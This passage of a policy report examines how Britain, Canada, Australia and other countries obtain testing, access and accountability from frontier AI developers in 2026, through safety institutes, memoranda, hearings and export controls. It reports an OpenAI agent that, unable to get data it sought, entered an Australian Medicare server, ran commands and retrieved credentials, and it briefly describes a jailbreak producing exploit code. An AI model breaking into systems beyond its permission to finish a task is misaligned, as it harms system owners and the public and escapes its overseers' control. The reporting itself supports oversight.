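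| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Technology department until July 2026; £66 million in 2025–26 | Results for Mythos and other named frontier models; free testing software |
| Canada | November 2024 | Industry department; C$50 million over five years, and C$50 million more in the 2026 strategy | Joint tests with other institutes |
| Australia | Early 2026 | Industry department; A$29.9 million over four years | Australian officials joined joint tests before the institute opened |
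| Japan | February 2024 | Hosted by a state technology agency, which supports it | Guides to evaluating AI and to testing it by simulated attack |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state electronics research institute, which supports it | Joint tests with other institutes |
| Singapore | May 2024 | University research centre that received S$50 million from 2022 | Joint tests of models in several languages, which it led |

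The Australian institute's budget averages about A$7.5 million a year, and the British institute's is more than ten times as large. Canada's original grant was C$10 million a year. That could pay for a capable research team, but probably not for a series of simulated networks and the computing power to run many models through them.

Staff numbers are harder to compare. The Japanese and South Korean institutes opened with a few dozen people at most. Canada's institute funds research at outside bodies, and Singapore's is a university centre, so both can call on scientists they do not employ. This arrangement suits long-term research better than testing a model within two weeks at a developer's request.

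The British institute stands out even more for its access to unreleased models than for its funding. In April 2026 it was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess the safety of Mythos, according to CEPA. Canada and Australia are as close to Washington on intelligence as Britain is, since all three belong to the Five Eyes alliance, but their institutes came later and had less to offer a developer seeking useful criticism before a release. More money could close that gap in time, but the White House's request in September showed that even an established tester can lose its place.

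### What the international network shares

The UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The members mainly share methods. In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore, they translated thousands of prompts and tested two models in ten languages, including Malay, Korean, Japanese and Kiswahili. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The testers also found that when a second AI model graded the answers, people needed to check its work. A later exercise tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The UK institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and several other national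 institutes use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If two institutes run the same test on the same software and get different results, they can at least tell whether the model caused the difference.

The language exercise used open-weight models, which any member of the network could run without asking the developer. But access to a closed model, including an unreleased one, depends on the developer's agreement with a particular institute, and network membership does not give the other institutes the same access.

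Chatham House describes the network as a loose channel for information about AI risks that was not designed for political action. Chatham House wants members to also use it in a crisis to exchange warnings about threats and support rapid response teams across borders. For now, a member that finds a dangerous capability in a model can alert the others, but the network cannot force the developer to act.

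### Many institutes or a few

Local languages are a good reason to have many institutes. A tester in London is unlikely to notice that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Malay. A developer could hire Malay speakers, but it has less reason to do so for a small market.

National security knowledge is another reason for countries to do some of their own testing, though it supports having a few cleared specialists in each country more than a full institute. Canadian officials know which control systems run their power stations and where those systems are weak, and they may not want to tell even an ally. CEPA notes that governments hold security information that frontier labs lack. Cleared specialists could use such information to run a secret test on a model that another country's institute had already examined for general dangers.

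The case for independent checking became stronger during 2026. By September the UK institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident of its own, and it was losing access to new American models. Other governments that relied on its results had no equal substitute. A second strong institute could have continued testing during the pause, but the American request might have applied to it too, because the official's reasoning would cover any foreign tester.

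However, very few people can design these tests, and the companies that build the models also want to hire them. If ten governments compete for the same specialists, several may end up with institutes that can only repeat simple tests. That could do harm, given the UK institute's warning about low budgets. A test run on a low budget may find nothing because the testers stopped too early, and a minister could then tell the public that the model is safe.

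Duplication also takes up the developer's time. Each extra government needs secure access, technical help and a reply to its findings, all in the last weeks before a release. CEPA warns that institutes could apply a patchwork of conflicting standards, and a separate G7 project on AI safety could add another set. Companies have an interest in exaggerating this burden, but a developer that can refuse every institute will probably choose the one or two whose comments it finds most useful.

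Building another Zero Energy would therefore be a poor use of a small budget for Canada or Australia. A team able to question British results and test models in local languages and against local systems would add more. On 30 November Burnham offered other countries the UK institute's expertise (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The offer would be most useful to them if it included findings on models before their release, but the developers would probably also have to agree to that.

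## Meetings, agreements and hearings with developers

A government that cannot test a model itself can still question the company that built it. Ministers can meet the company's executives or sign a memorandum of understanding with it, and a parliamentary committee can invite it to a hearing. A foreign developer can usually decline, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to most such requests in 2026.

### Canada's talks with Anthropic about Mythos

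*Canadian banks, regulators discussed Mythos AI, minister to meet with Anthropic* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported on 13 April that Solomon's officials would meet Anthropic that evening and he would meet its senior leaders the next day. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview less than a week earlier.

After Tuesday's meeting, Solomon said that Canada's institutions and security systems could withstand any threat from Mythos (Osman and Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada can withstand cybersecurity risks posed by Mythos, Solomon says*). He told Osman and Hemmadi that he had felt confident both before and after the meeting. He credited the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which is part of the country's signals intelligence agency.

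Solomon said he and the executives had discussed Mythos and Project Glasswing. He would not say whether he had asked for access to Mythos, and gave no other details about that discussion. Anthropic also briefed him on its safety protocols and on when it would report a user's behaviour to the authorities. No Canadian department or company was on Anthropic's access list at the time, so the institute he cited had presumably not tested Mythos.

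The Canadian government could have said whether it had asked for access without exposing weak points in its systems, which ministers have good reason to keep quiet about. People who run Canadian hospitals or power companies could have used the answer in their own planning. Nobody outside the meeting could tell whether Anthropic had told Solomon more than it had already published, or had promised Canada anything.

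### What the memoranda contain

A memorandum at least puts a company's intentions in writing. The UK has signed one with each of the three best-known frontier developers, and Australia signed one with Anthropic on 1 April 2026.

| | UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Continued research with the AI Security Institute | Possible expansion of work with the institute | Priority technical access to frontier models for the institute | No clause on testing |
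| Information sharing | Data on how people use Anthropic's models | Possible new programme for sharing technical information | Exchange on capabilities, signs of faster progress and security risks | "Technical exchanges" with the Australian institute; data on use |
| Investment | Talks on supply chains and infrastructure | Possible role in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres | Support for automated laboratories; no financial commitments | Possible larger presence; operations to follow the government's data centre expectations |
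| Duration | None stated | None stated | 36 months | None stated |
| Enforceability | Not legally binding | Not legally binding | Not legally binding | No legal effect intended |

Google DeepMind has made the firmest promise on testing. But DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) does not specify whether the institute's "priority technical access" begins before a model's release, how long it lasts or whether testers can switch off the safeguards.

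OpenAI agreed to work with the UK government on understanding and reducing security risks, but DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists most of the practical steps as things the partnership "may include". In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the company and the UK's AI Security Institute agree only to continue their research together, so Anthropic broke no specific promise in that document when it withheld two models from the institute in September 2026.

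The institute may have firmer terms that are not public, because all three British memoranda leave room for separate binding agreements. It also has its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind. According to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the memorandum covers shared data, joint publications and work on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

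Anthropic's description of its memorandum with Australia goes further than the signed text. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would take part in "joint safety and security evaluations" with the Australian AI Safety Institute, and compared this to its arrangements with institutes in the United States, the UK and Japan. The text published by the Australian Government (2026) mentions technical exchanges and collaborations, but not evaluations, so Anthropic could skip them without departing from what it signed. Australia was not ready for evaluations in any case, because it was still setting up the institute in late May, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

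Australia's most useful gain was probably Anthropic's agreement to follow the government's expectations for data centres. A company that wants land and electricity has a reason to keep that promise even though no court will enforce it.

None of the four memoranda provides for the developer to notify the government when one of its systems causes harm. South Australia's experience suggests that a friendly relationship does not make up for this omission. The state's premier, Peter Malinauskas, signed a memorandum at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in August 2026 (Godde, *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer*). That month OpenAI learned that one of its models had entered a Medicare data system in June, but it did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

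### Canada and OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after an automated system flagged it and staff reviewed it. The reviewers did not report her to the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, the company's threshold for doing so.

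Solomon called OpenAI's representatives to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February with him and the justice, public safety and culture ministers. The ministers asked how the company would prevent a repeat and requested a direct line between OpenAI and Canadian police. Solomon said afterwards that the ministers were disappointed to hear of "no substantial new safety measures", according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*.

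O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, replied two days later in a letter to Solomon that made four commitments. OpenAI would keep strengthening its rules for reporting users to the police, set up the direct line, send users in distress to local help, and get better at catching banned users who open new accounts. The last was necessary because the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

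OpenAI also disclosed in the letter that it had already loosened its threshold for reporting users. Staff could now report a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI said that under the new rules it would have reported the account it closed in June. O'Leary wrote that the company had started refining its criteria "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the work came before the shooting. The date matters because OpenAI might have reported the account to the police in time if it had reviewed old cases under the looser rules. Global News asked OpenAI when the changes took effect but got no answer.

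Solomon welcomed the commitments but complained that they came without a detailed plan. He spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) reports that, according to Solomon, Altman agreed to apply the new rules to previously flagged cases and to send the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) any that the company had missed. Altman also promised a report on the systems OpenAI was building to identify high-risk users. The company committed only to assessing how it might bring Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts into its reviews.

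Solomon then asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's work. By 10 April the institute had access to all of the company's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). That is more than Canada is known to have obtained from Anthropic over Mythos. Checking how OpenAI's staff apply the protocols would be harder than reading them and would require records of real cases.

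OpenAI's commitments are not binding. The letter sets no deadlines, and the company can change its reporting rules again without asking Canada. The Logic reported that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the changes "cold comfort" to those affected by the shooting and wanted federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. In September his government announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in California over its failure to warn the police, according to the Rossland Telegraph's *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI* (2026). Winning the lawsuit could bring compensation for what happened in 2025, but would not necessarily make OpenAI keep the promises it made to Solomon.

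British Columbia's privacy commissioner had less success with a voluntary request. In February the office asked OpenAI about its policies and its chatbot's interactions with the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but the company did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce the information in September. OpenAI then asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, as paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports. The office still has to win in court, but it no longer relies on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation.

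### The Australian hearing of October 2026

Prime Minister Albanese revealed the Medicare breach in September and told OpenAI's Sam Altman directly of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Zimmermann (2026) in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*. *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* (White) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both declined to attend a Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, and that the hearing did not go ahead. Five days later, both companies sent executives to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney.

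Altman declined to appear at the Australian inquiry. OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, who began with an apology. Kwon said OpenAI would tell affected parties about a breach immediately and keep them updated, review its agents' activity in tests back to November 2025, and add monitoring while it trained new models (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

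Under questioning, Kwon said that OpenAI had delayed its warning because it wanted more facts, and that it had learned to "inform even with partial information". It had emailed technical staff because people inside the company saw the breach as a technical matter. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

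Australians also learned at the hearing that OpenAI's agents had entered at least five federal and state government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. Kwon said the company had found no further cases involving Australian websites, but the committee had no independent way to check this.

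Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. He said it would notify the government within days if it did find a breach. On copyright, Anthropic's special envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, told the committee it was "technically impossible" to obtain agreements for everything used in training. Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report AI incidents.

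### Summoning a foreign executive

Kwon came to Sydney by choice, but Australian parliamentary committees can normally summon witnesses and demand documents. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can impose up to six months in prison on a person who refuses, and a fine of up to A$25,000 on a company. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the threat of prison could persuade a visiting executive to testify.

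This power works on people in the country, whatever their nationality. It has little practical force against an executive who stays in California, because Australian officials cannot arrest anyone there. Altman could therefore decline to appear without real legal risk.

Canada and the UK face the same limit. In 2019 the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee, which later questioned Solomon, summoned Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook, but neither came. In 2018 the UK House of Commons was able to get internal Facebook documents from Ted Kramer, an American software founder who was suing Facebook, because he happened to be visiting London. Parliament's serjeant at arms went to his hotel, and Kramer handed over the documents after officials warned him that he could face a fine or prison.

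A committee can also summon a developer's local staff, and Anthropic was preparing to open a Sydney office in April. But staff hired to sell to Australian businesses may know little about how the company trains and tests its models in San Francisco.

Testimony is also of limited use in seeking a remedy, because the 1987 Act generally stops courts from using what a witness tells a committee as evidence against them. Kwon could therefore admit failings more freely, but if Australia decides that OpenAI broke the law, prosecutors will have to prove the facts by other means.

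### Speed, influence and remedies

Voluntary dealings are fast, but developers are likely to cooperate least when the information could hurt them, which is often when a government most needs it. OpenAI sent Canadian ministers its commitments within two days of meeting them, whereas the privacy commissioner was still waiting for documents after eight months, despite having the legal power to demand them. However, the ministers mostly asked for changes that put little burden on OpenAI, while the commissioner wanted details of the chatbot's conversations with a killer at a time when victims' families were suing the company.

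Supporters of private meetings also expect executives to be more candid in them, since an executive might tell a minister about an unrepaired flaw but never describe it in public. This is plausible, but Canada's April meeting provides no evidence for it because Solomon disclosed so little. The best-documented example of candour is Kwon's testimony at a public hearing, given after an embarrassing incident and with MPs pressing him for details.

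Critics worry that these relationships give companies influence. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests that officials who come to depend on a company's tools will be more inclined to favour it in policy decisions. The memoranda mix safety with sales. Google DeepMind's memorandum covers both the British institute's access to models and a proposed "Gemini for Government" product. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, and Anthropic describes this as building on its memorandum. The British memoranda say that they do not prejudice procurement decisions, and there is no evidence that Anthropic got gentler treatment from regulators in return. Even so, a government that relies on one company's model to run a public service will find it harder to threaten that company with exclusion.

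A more serious weakness is that Australia cannot enforce what Kwon promised in October. If OpenAI is slow to report its next breach, Australia can only complain, cancel contracts or call him back. Albanese now plans a safety regulator that would enforce legislated standards on all frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). The hearing may make such a law easier to pass, because both companies are now on record as welcoming mandatory reporting.

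Some of the necessary law may already exist. Carly Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner, told the privacy association IAPP that many AI companies calling for regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". She thinks they have largely ignored cyber security rules that apply to them.

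## Access to restricted models

The memoranda that Britain and Australia signed do not give their hospitals, banks or cyber agencies access to models that developers have withheld from general release. A foreign organisation needs the developer's approval to use such a model, and the US government can overrule the developer. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government both made decisions about access to Claude Mythos, and other governments had no formal role in them.

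### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations to find and fix software flaws with the model, began on 7 April with eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered members up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Members could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and run simulated attacks on their own systems. Maintainers of open-source software could apply to join, but the announcement described no way for foreign ministries or banks to apply.

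Organisations outside the programme still benefited from fixes to widely used software. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, for example, a Canadian hospital gets the repair with its next update. But the American partners had no reason to scan software written only for Canadian hospitals, so the hospital gets no such help with that software.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after consulting its existing partners and the US government. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new members include power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and many vendors whose code others rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. A successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most members a major attack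 could affect more than 100 million people. Canada and Australia each have fewer than 50 million people, so a power company that serves only one of them would struggle to qualify on those grounds.

The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and repairing flaws was now the slow part of the work. Access is therefore worth much less to an organisation that lacks the engineers to repair them.

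### Which governments and banks had Mythos

Before the June expansion, Anthropic had given only the US and UK governments access to Mythos Preview, according to Information Age. It had briefed Australian agencies on the model without letting them use it.

Solomon announced on 2 June that Canada had joined Project Glasswing and had access to Mythos through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) reports that he would not say which companies had access. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* quotes a statement in which he said Mythos would help the country's cyber defenders understand vulnerabilities and test systems. He did not mention the Canadian AI Safety Institute as a user.

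The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, welcomed the programme's extension to the Australian government and private companies. Anthropic confirmed that Australian organisations would get the model but named none of them.

The evidence for Japan and South Korea is weaker. Both were on a list of 14 countries that the Financial Times published and IDM, an Australian trade publication, relayed. Anthropic would not confirm the list. The list also gives only the new members' locations, so it does not show that the Japanese or South Korean government had the model. Singapore was not on the list, but Anthropic mentioned more than 15 countries, so at least two were missing.

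Banks in most countries had to wait longer for access than their governments did. By 26 April several large American banks had Mythos, and Anthropic planned to offer it to European and British ones, people familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report carried by Cyprus Mail (2026). Three days later an official of Germany's central bank urged European governments to ask the company, "or rather the United States", for the technology, according to The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026). He evidently thought Washington would have the final say, and the export-control order confirmed this more than six weeks later.

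OpenAI offered European banks GPT-5.5 in the meantime, which Payment Expert (2026) described as a close replacement. Euro zone banks still had no access to Mythos in July, Euronext reported. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank confirmed the exclusion but told banks that "lack of access is no excuse for inertia", according to Start Magazine. Canadian banks would not say whether they had the model, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*.

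| | Government access before 2 June | After the June expansion | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes; the AI Security Institute tested the model | Yes | Anthropic planned access in April |
| Canada | None | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Would not say |
| Australia | Briefings only | Announced for government and companies | Not known |
| Japan and South Korea | None | Organisations in both countries, reportedly | Not known |
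| Singapore | None | Not on the reported list | Not known |
| Euro zone | None | Organisations in several countries, reportedly | No access in July |

### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

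Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

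*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned that the controls could also cover indirect use. A sales or coding tool might pass its users' requests to Fable 5 without their knowledge, so a company in Toronto or Sydney could lose part of a product even if it had never dealt with Anthropic.

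The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but if it is correct, the order denied foreigners an ability they could still get from other models.

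The order did not name the older Mythos Preview. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that some Glasswing members could still use it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security may have been one of them, though neither Solomon nor Anthropic said so at the time. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

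On 13 and 14 June the British government lobbied the White House for an exemption. Carney told reporters in Ireland on 14 June that the ban showed the danger of relying too much on certain models. On 17 June President Trump met other G7 leaders and AI executives at Evian, France. RUSI writes that they did not discuss the order and that nothing conclusive came of the meeting, although there was talk at the summit of a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced models.

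The US Commerce Department first eased the ban on Friday 26 June. It let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but kept the ban on Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. All of the partners were American.

On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but refused more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic announced the same day that access to Mythos 5 was also back, though a day earlier it was still negotiating with the government over Glasswing members abroad. Ordinary subscribers in London and Ottawa therefore had a firm date for the return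 of Fable 5 before foreign cyber defenders had one for Mythos 5.

### What allies were told and what they could do

Britain probably had the best case for an exemption, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, alongside the US government and private testers. But City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the ban for every country at once. They did so for Fable 5, but they exempted only Americans from the ban on Mythos 5.

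Allied governments could complain, lobby or switch to other models. The Lowy Institute describes the shutdown as a withdrawal of access "without recourse", and no foreign government is known to have found a legal way to challenge it. Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated the end of the ban between themselves. Anthropic has publicly committed to giving US agencies earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for their own tests, but it made no comparable commitments to foreign governments.

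Carney avoided blaming Washington, saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this". He called on countries to diversify (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call" (BetaKit, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). Gomez has a commercial interest in saying so, since Cohere sells one of the alternatives, but his point holds. Buying from a second American developer would help if Anthropic had a technical failure or raised its prices, but it would help much less against an American order, as OpenAI's customers found two weeks later.

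### The American framework for new models

Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June, the same day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing. The order asks developers to give US agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days, but the White House cut it after lobbying. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. RUSI notes that the government gets access before any other trusted partner.

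Formally, a developer can refuse. According to the legal journal Just Security, the order describes the framework as voluntary, says that it does not create a licensing system, and does not invoke an existing statute.

Events in June made refusal look risky. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. The company said this process should not become "the long-term default", according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, argued that the executive order had in effect made approval compulsory, citing the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as evidence. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion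 later in the year. By then the administration had reportedly finished the detailed framework (in early August) but declined to publish it.

The argument is that a licence is a permission a company needs to sell its product. If a developer expects the government to stop a release that officials have not cleared, it will wait for clearance whether or not a statute requires it to. Just Security replies that courts would quickly block a permit system with no basis in statute. That may well protect American users, but it does little for foreigners, because the June order rested on export controls, a power the government already had. For users abroad, "licensing" is close to a literal description, since the Commerce Department required a licence until 30 June.

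Foreign governments cannot see the threshold, so they cannot predict which models Washington will hold back. The framework also gives them no part in the 30-day preview. Even an ally's testers may have to wait, as Britain's did in September. The EU's AI Act also gives officials access to models, but RUSI points out that it does so under published rules.

### Applying since October 2026

Most defenders now apply to Anthropic for access instead of being invited. In August, Anthropic began offering Mythos 5 to business customers through a product that scans their code, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* describes. On 6 October it opened three tiers of access to its strongest models, on terms set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

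| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Simulated attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
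| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure belong in the Defense tier, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, so a foreign cyber agency that joined in June is now in the only tier where the US government helps decide on applications.

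Some of the conditions are awkward for a government. A government team that wants Red Team Access has to give Anthropic its name, its leader and its approximate size, and prove its skill with certificates, published work or a redacted test report. An intelligence agency may not want to tell a foreign company who leads its hacking team. Anthropic also retains data from users of the programme to monitor for misuse, and if an agency is testing its own defences, that data would reveal the weaknesses it finds. Organisations that already have an exemption for Mythos or Fable can avoid this retention for internal work.

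Approval normally covers only an organisation's own code and systems. Work for customers needs separate approval, and Anthropic does not explain how this applies to a national cyber centre that scans hospitals belonging to other public bodies. The company can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### Testing, defence and ordinary use

A testing institute needs only brief access for a small team, but it needs that access before release. The UK had such an arrangement for Fable 5, but the arrangement did not protect British companies on 12 June. The institute had already finished its testing by then, and the order made no exception for the UK despite its help.

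Defenders need lasting access so that they can attack their own systems with the model, pass the findings to whoever can fix the flaws, and scan again after each change. Canada obtained this kind of access through its cyber centre in June. That does not entitle the Canadian AI Safety Institute to see the next model before its release, or a Canadian bank to use the current one. A country can also help test a model while many of its own defenders lack access to it. Britain's institute was testing Mythos in April, when British banks were still waiting for it.

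A business that uses a model to write reports or answer customers wants a steady service, a predictable price and some warning before the service ends. Anthropic can sell to such a business without vetting it because the safeguards stay on. Those safeguards also make an ordinary subscription a poor substitute for Mythos. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless security requests along with the dangerous ones, so a hospital that buys Fable 5 for paperwork may be unable to use it to check whether a flaw in its network is real.

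The uses also differ in how easily a customer can replace the model. On 12 June a business could move its paperwork to Opus 4.8, though it might have had to check the results again. Defenders can also do a lot with weaker models, and Australia advises its agencies that they do not need the most capable ones. A testing institute has no substitute, because it cannot learn what Mythos 5 can do by examining Opus 4.8.

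## Reporting and handling an AI incident: the Australian Medicare case

In June 2026, an OpenAI model that nobody in Australia could have applied to use entered an Australian government health website. OpenAI was running the model internally for training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. Withholding a model protects outsiders only while it stays within the company's systems, and this one could reach the internet.

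The Australian government learned of the intrusion only when OpenAI emailed a public inbox 84 days later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after that.

### What the agent reached

OpenAI had asked the model, working as an agent, to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent got in at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia. Albanese has used the date in California, where it was still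 18 June.

According to OpenAI, the agent ran commands on the server, wrote files to it and retrieved internal files, credentials (passwords or access keys) and aggregate statistics. OpenAI says the agent did not access individual records, and Albanese said the government believed the agent had obtained no personal information. *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), from the AI incident news site Bot Mutiny, lists three other public bodies whose systems OpenAI's agents reached that month.

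| Body | What OpenAI says its agents obtained | When OpenAI told it |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Internal files, credentials and aggregate Medicare statistics | 10 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Application settings, operational logs and website metadata | 18 September |
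| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Statistics that appear to have been public; attempts to get past access controls failed | 24 September |

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because by early October neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. The Record, a cyber security news outlet, studied archived copies of the Medicare site and found that the site had allowed guest queries since an upgrade in March 2025. Some of the agent's access may therefore have been ordinary use, and the files it wrote may have been chart images that the site creates whenever a visitor requests one. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record it was unclear whether the episode counted as a hack. However, after The Record published its analysis, OpenAI said that the agent had run commands and retrieved credentials, and those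 actions are much harder to explain as ordinary use.

### Where the warning stalled

Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. These records and OpenAI's account together show how long each stage took.

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had noticed the breach | 18 June to about 12 August | About 55 days |
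| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | About 12 August to 10 September | About 29 days |
| Services Australia had the email, but the prime minister's office had not heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |
| The prime minister's office knew, but the public did not | 19 to 24 September | 5 days |

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found the breach. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account. In early September Sam Altman met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister. Marles said Altman did not mention the incident.

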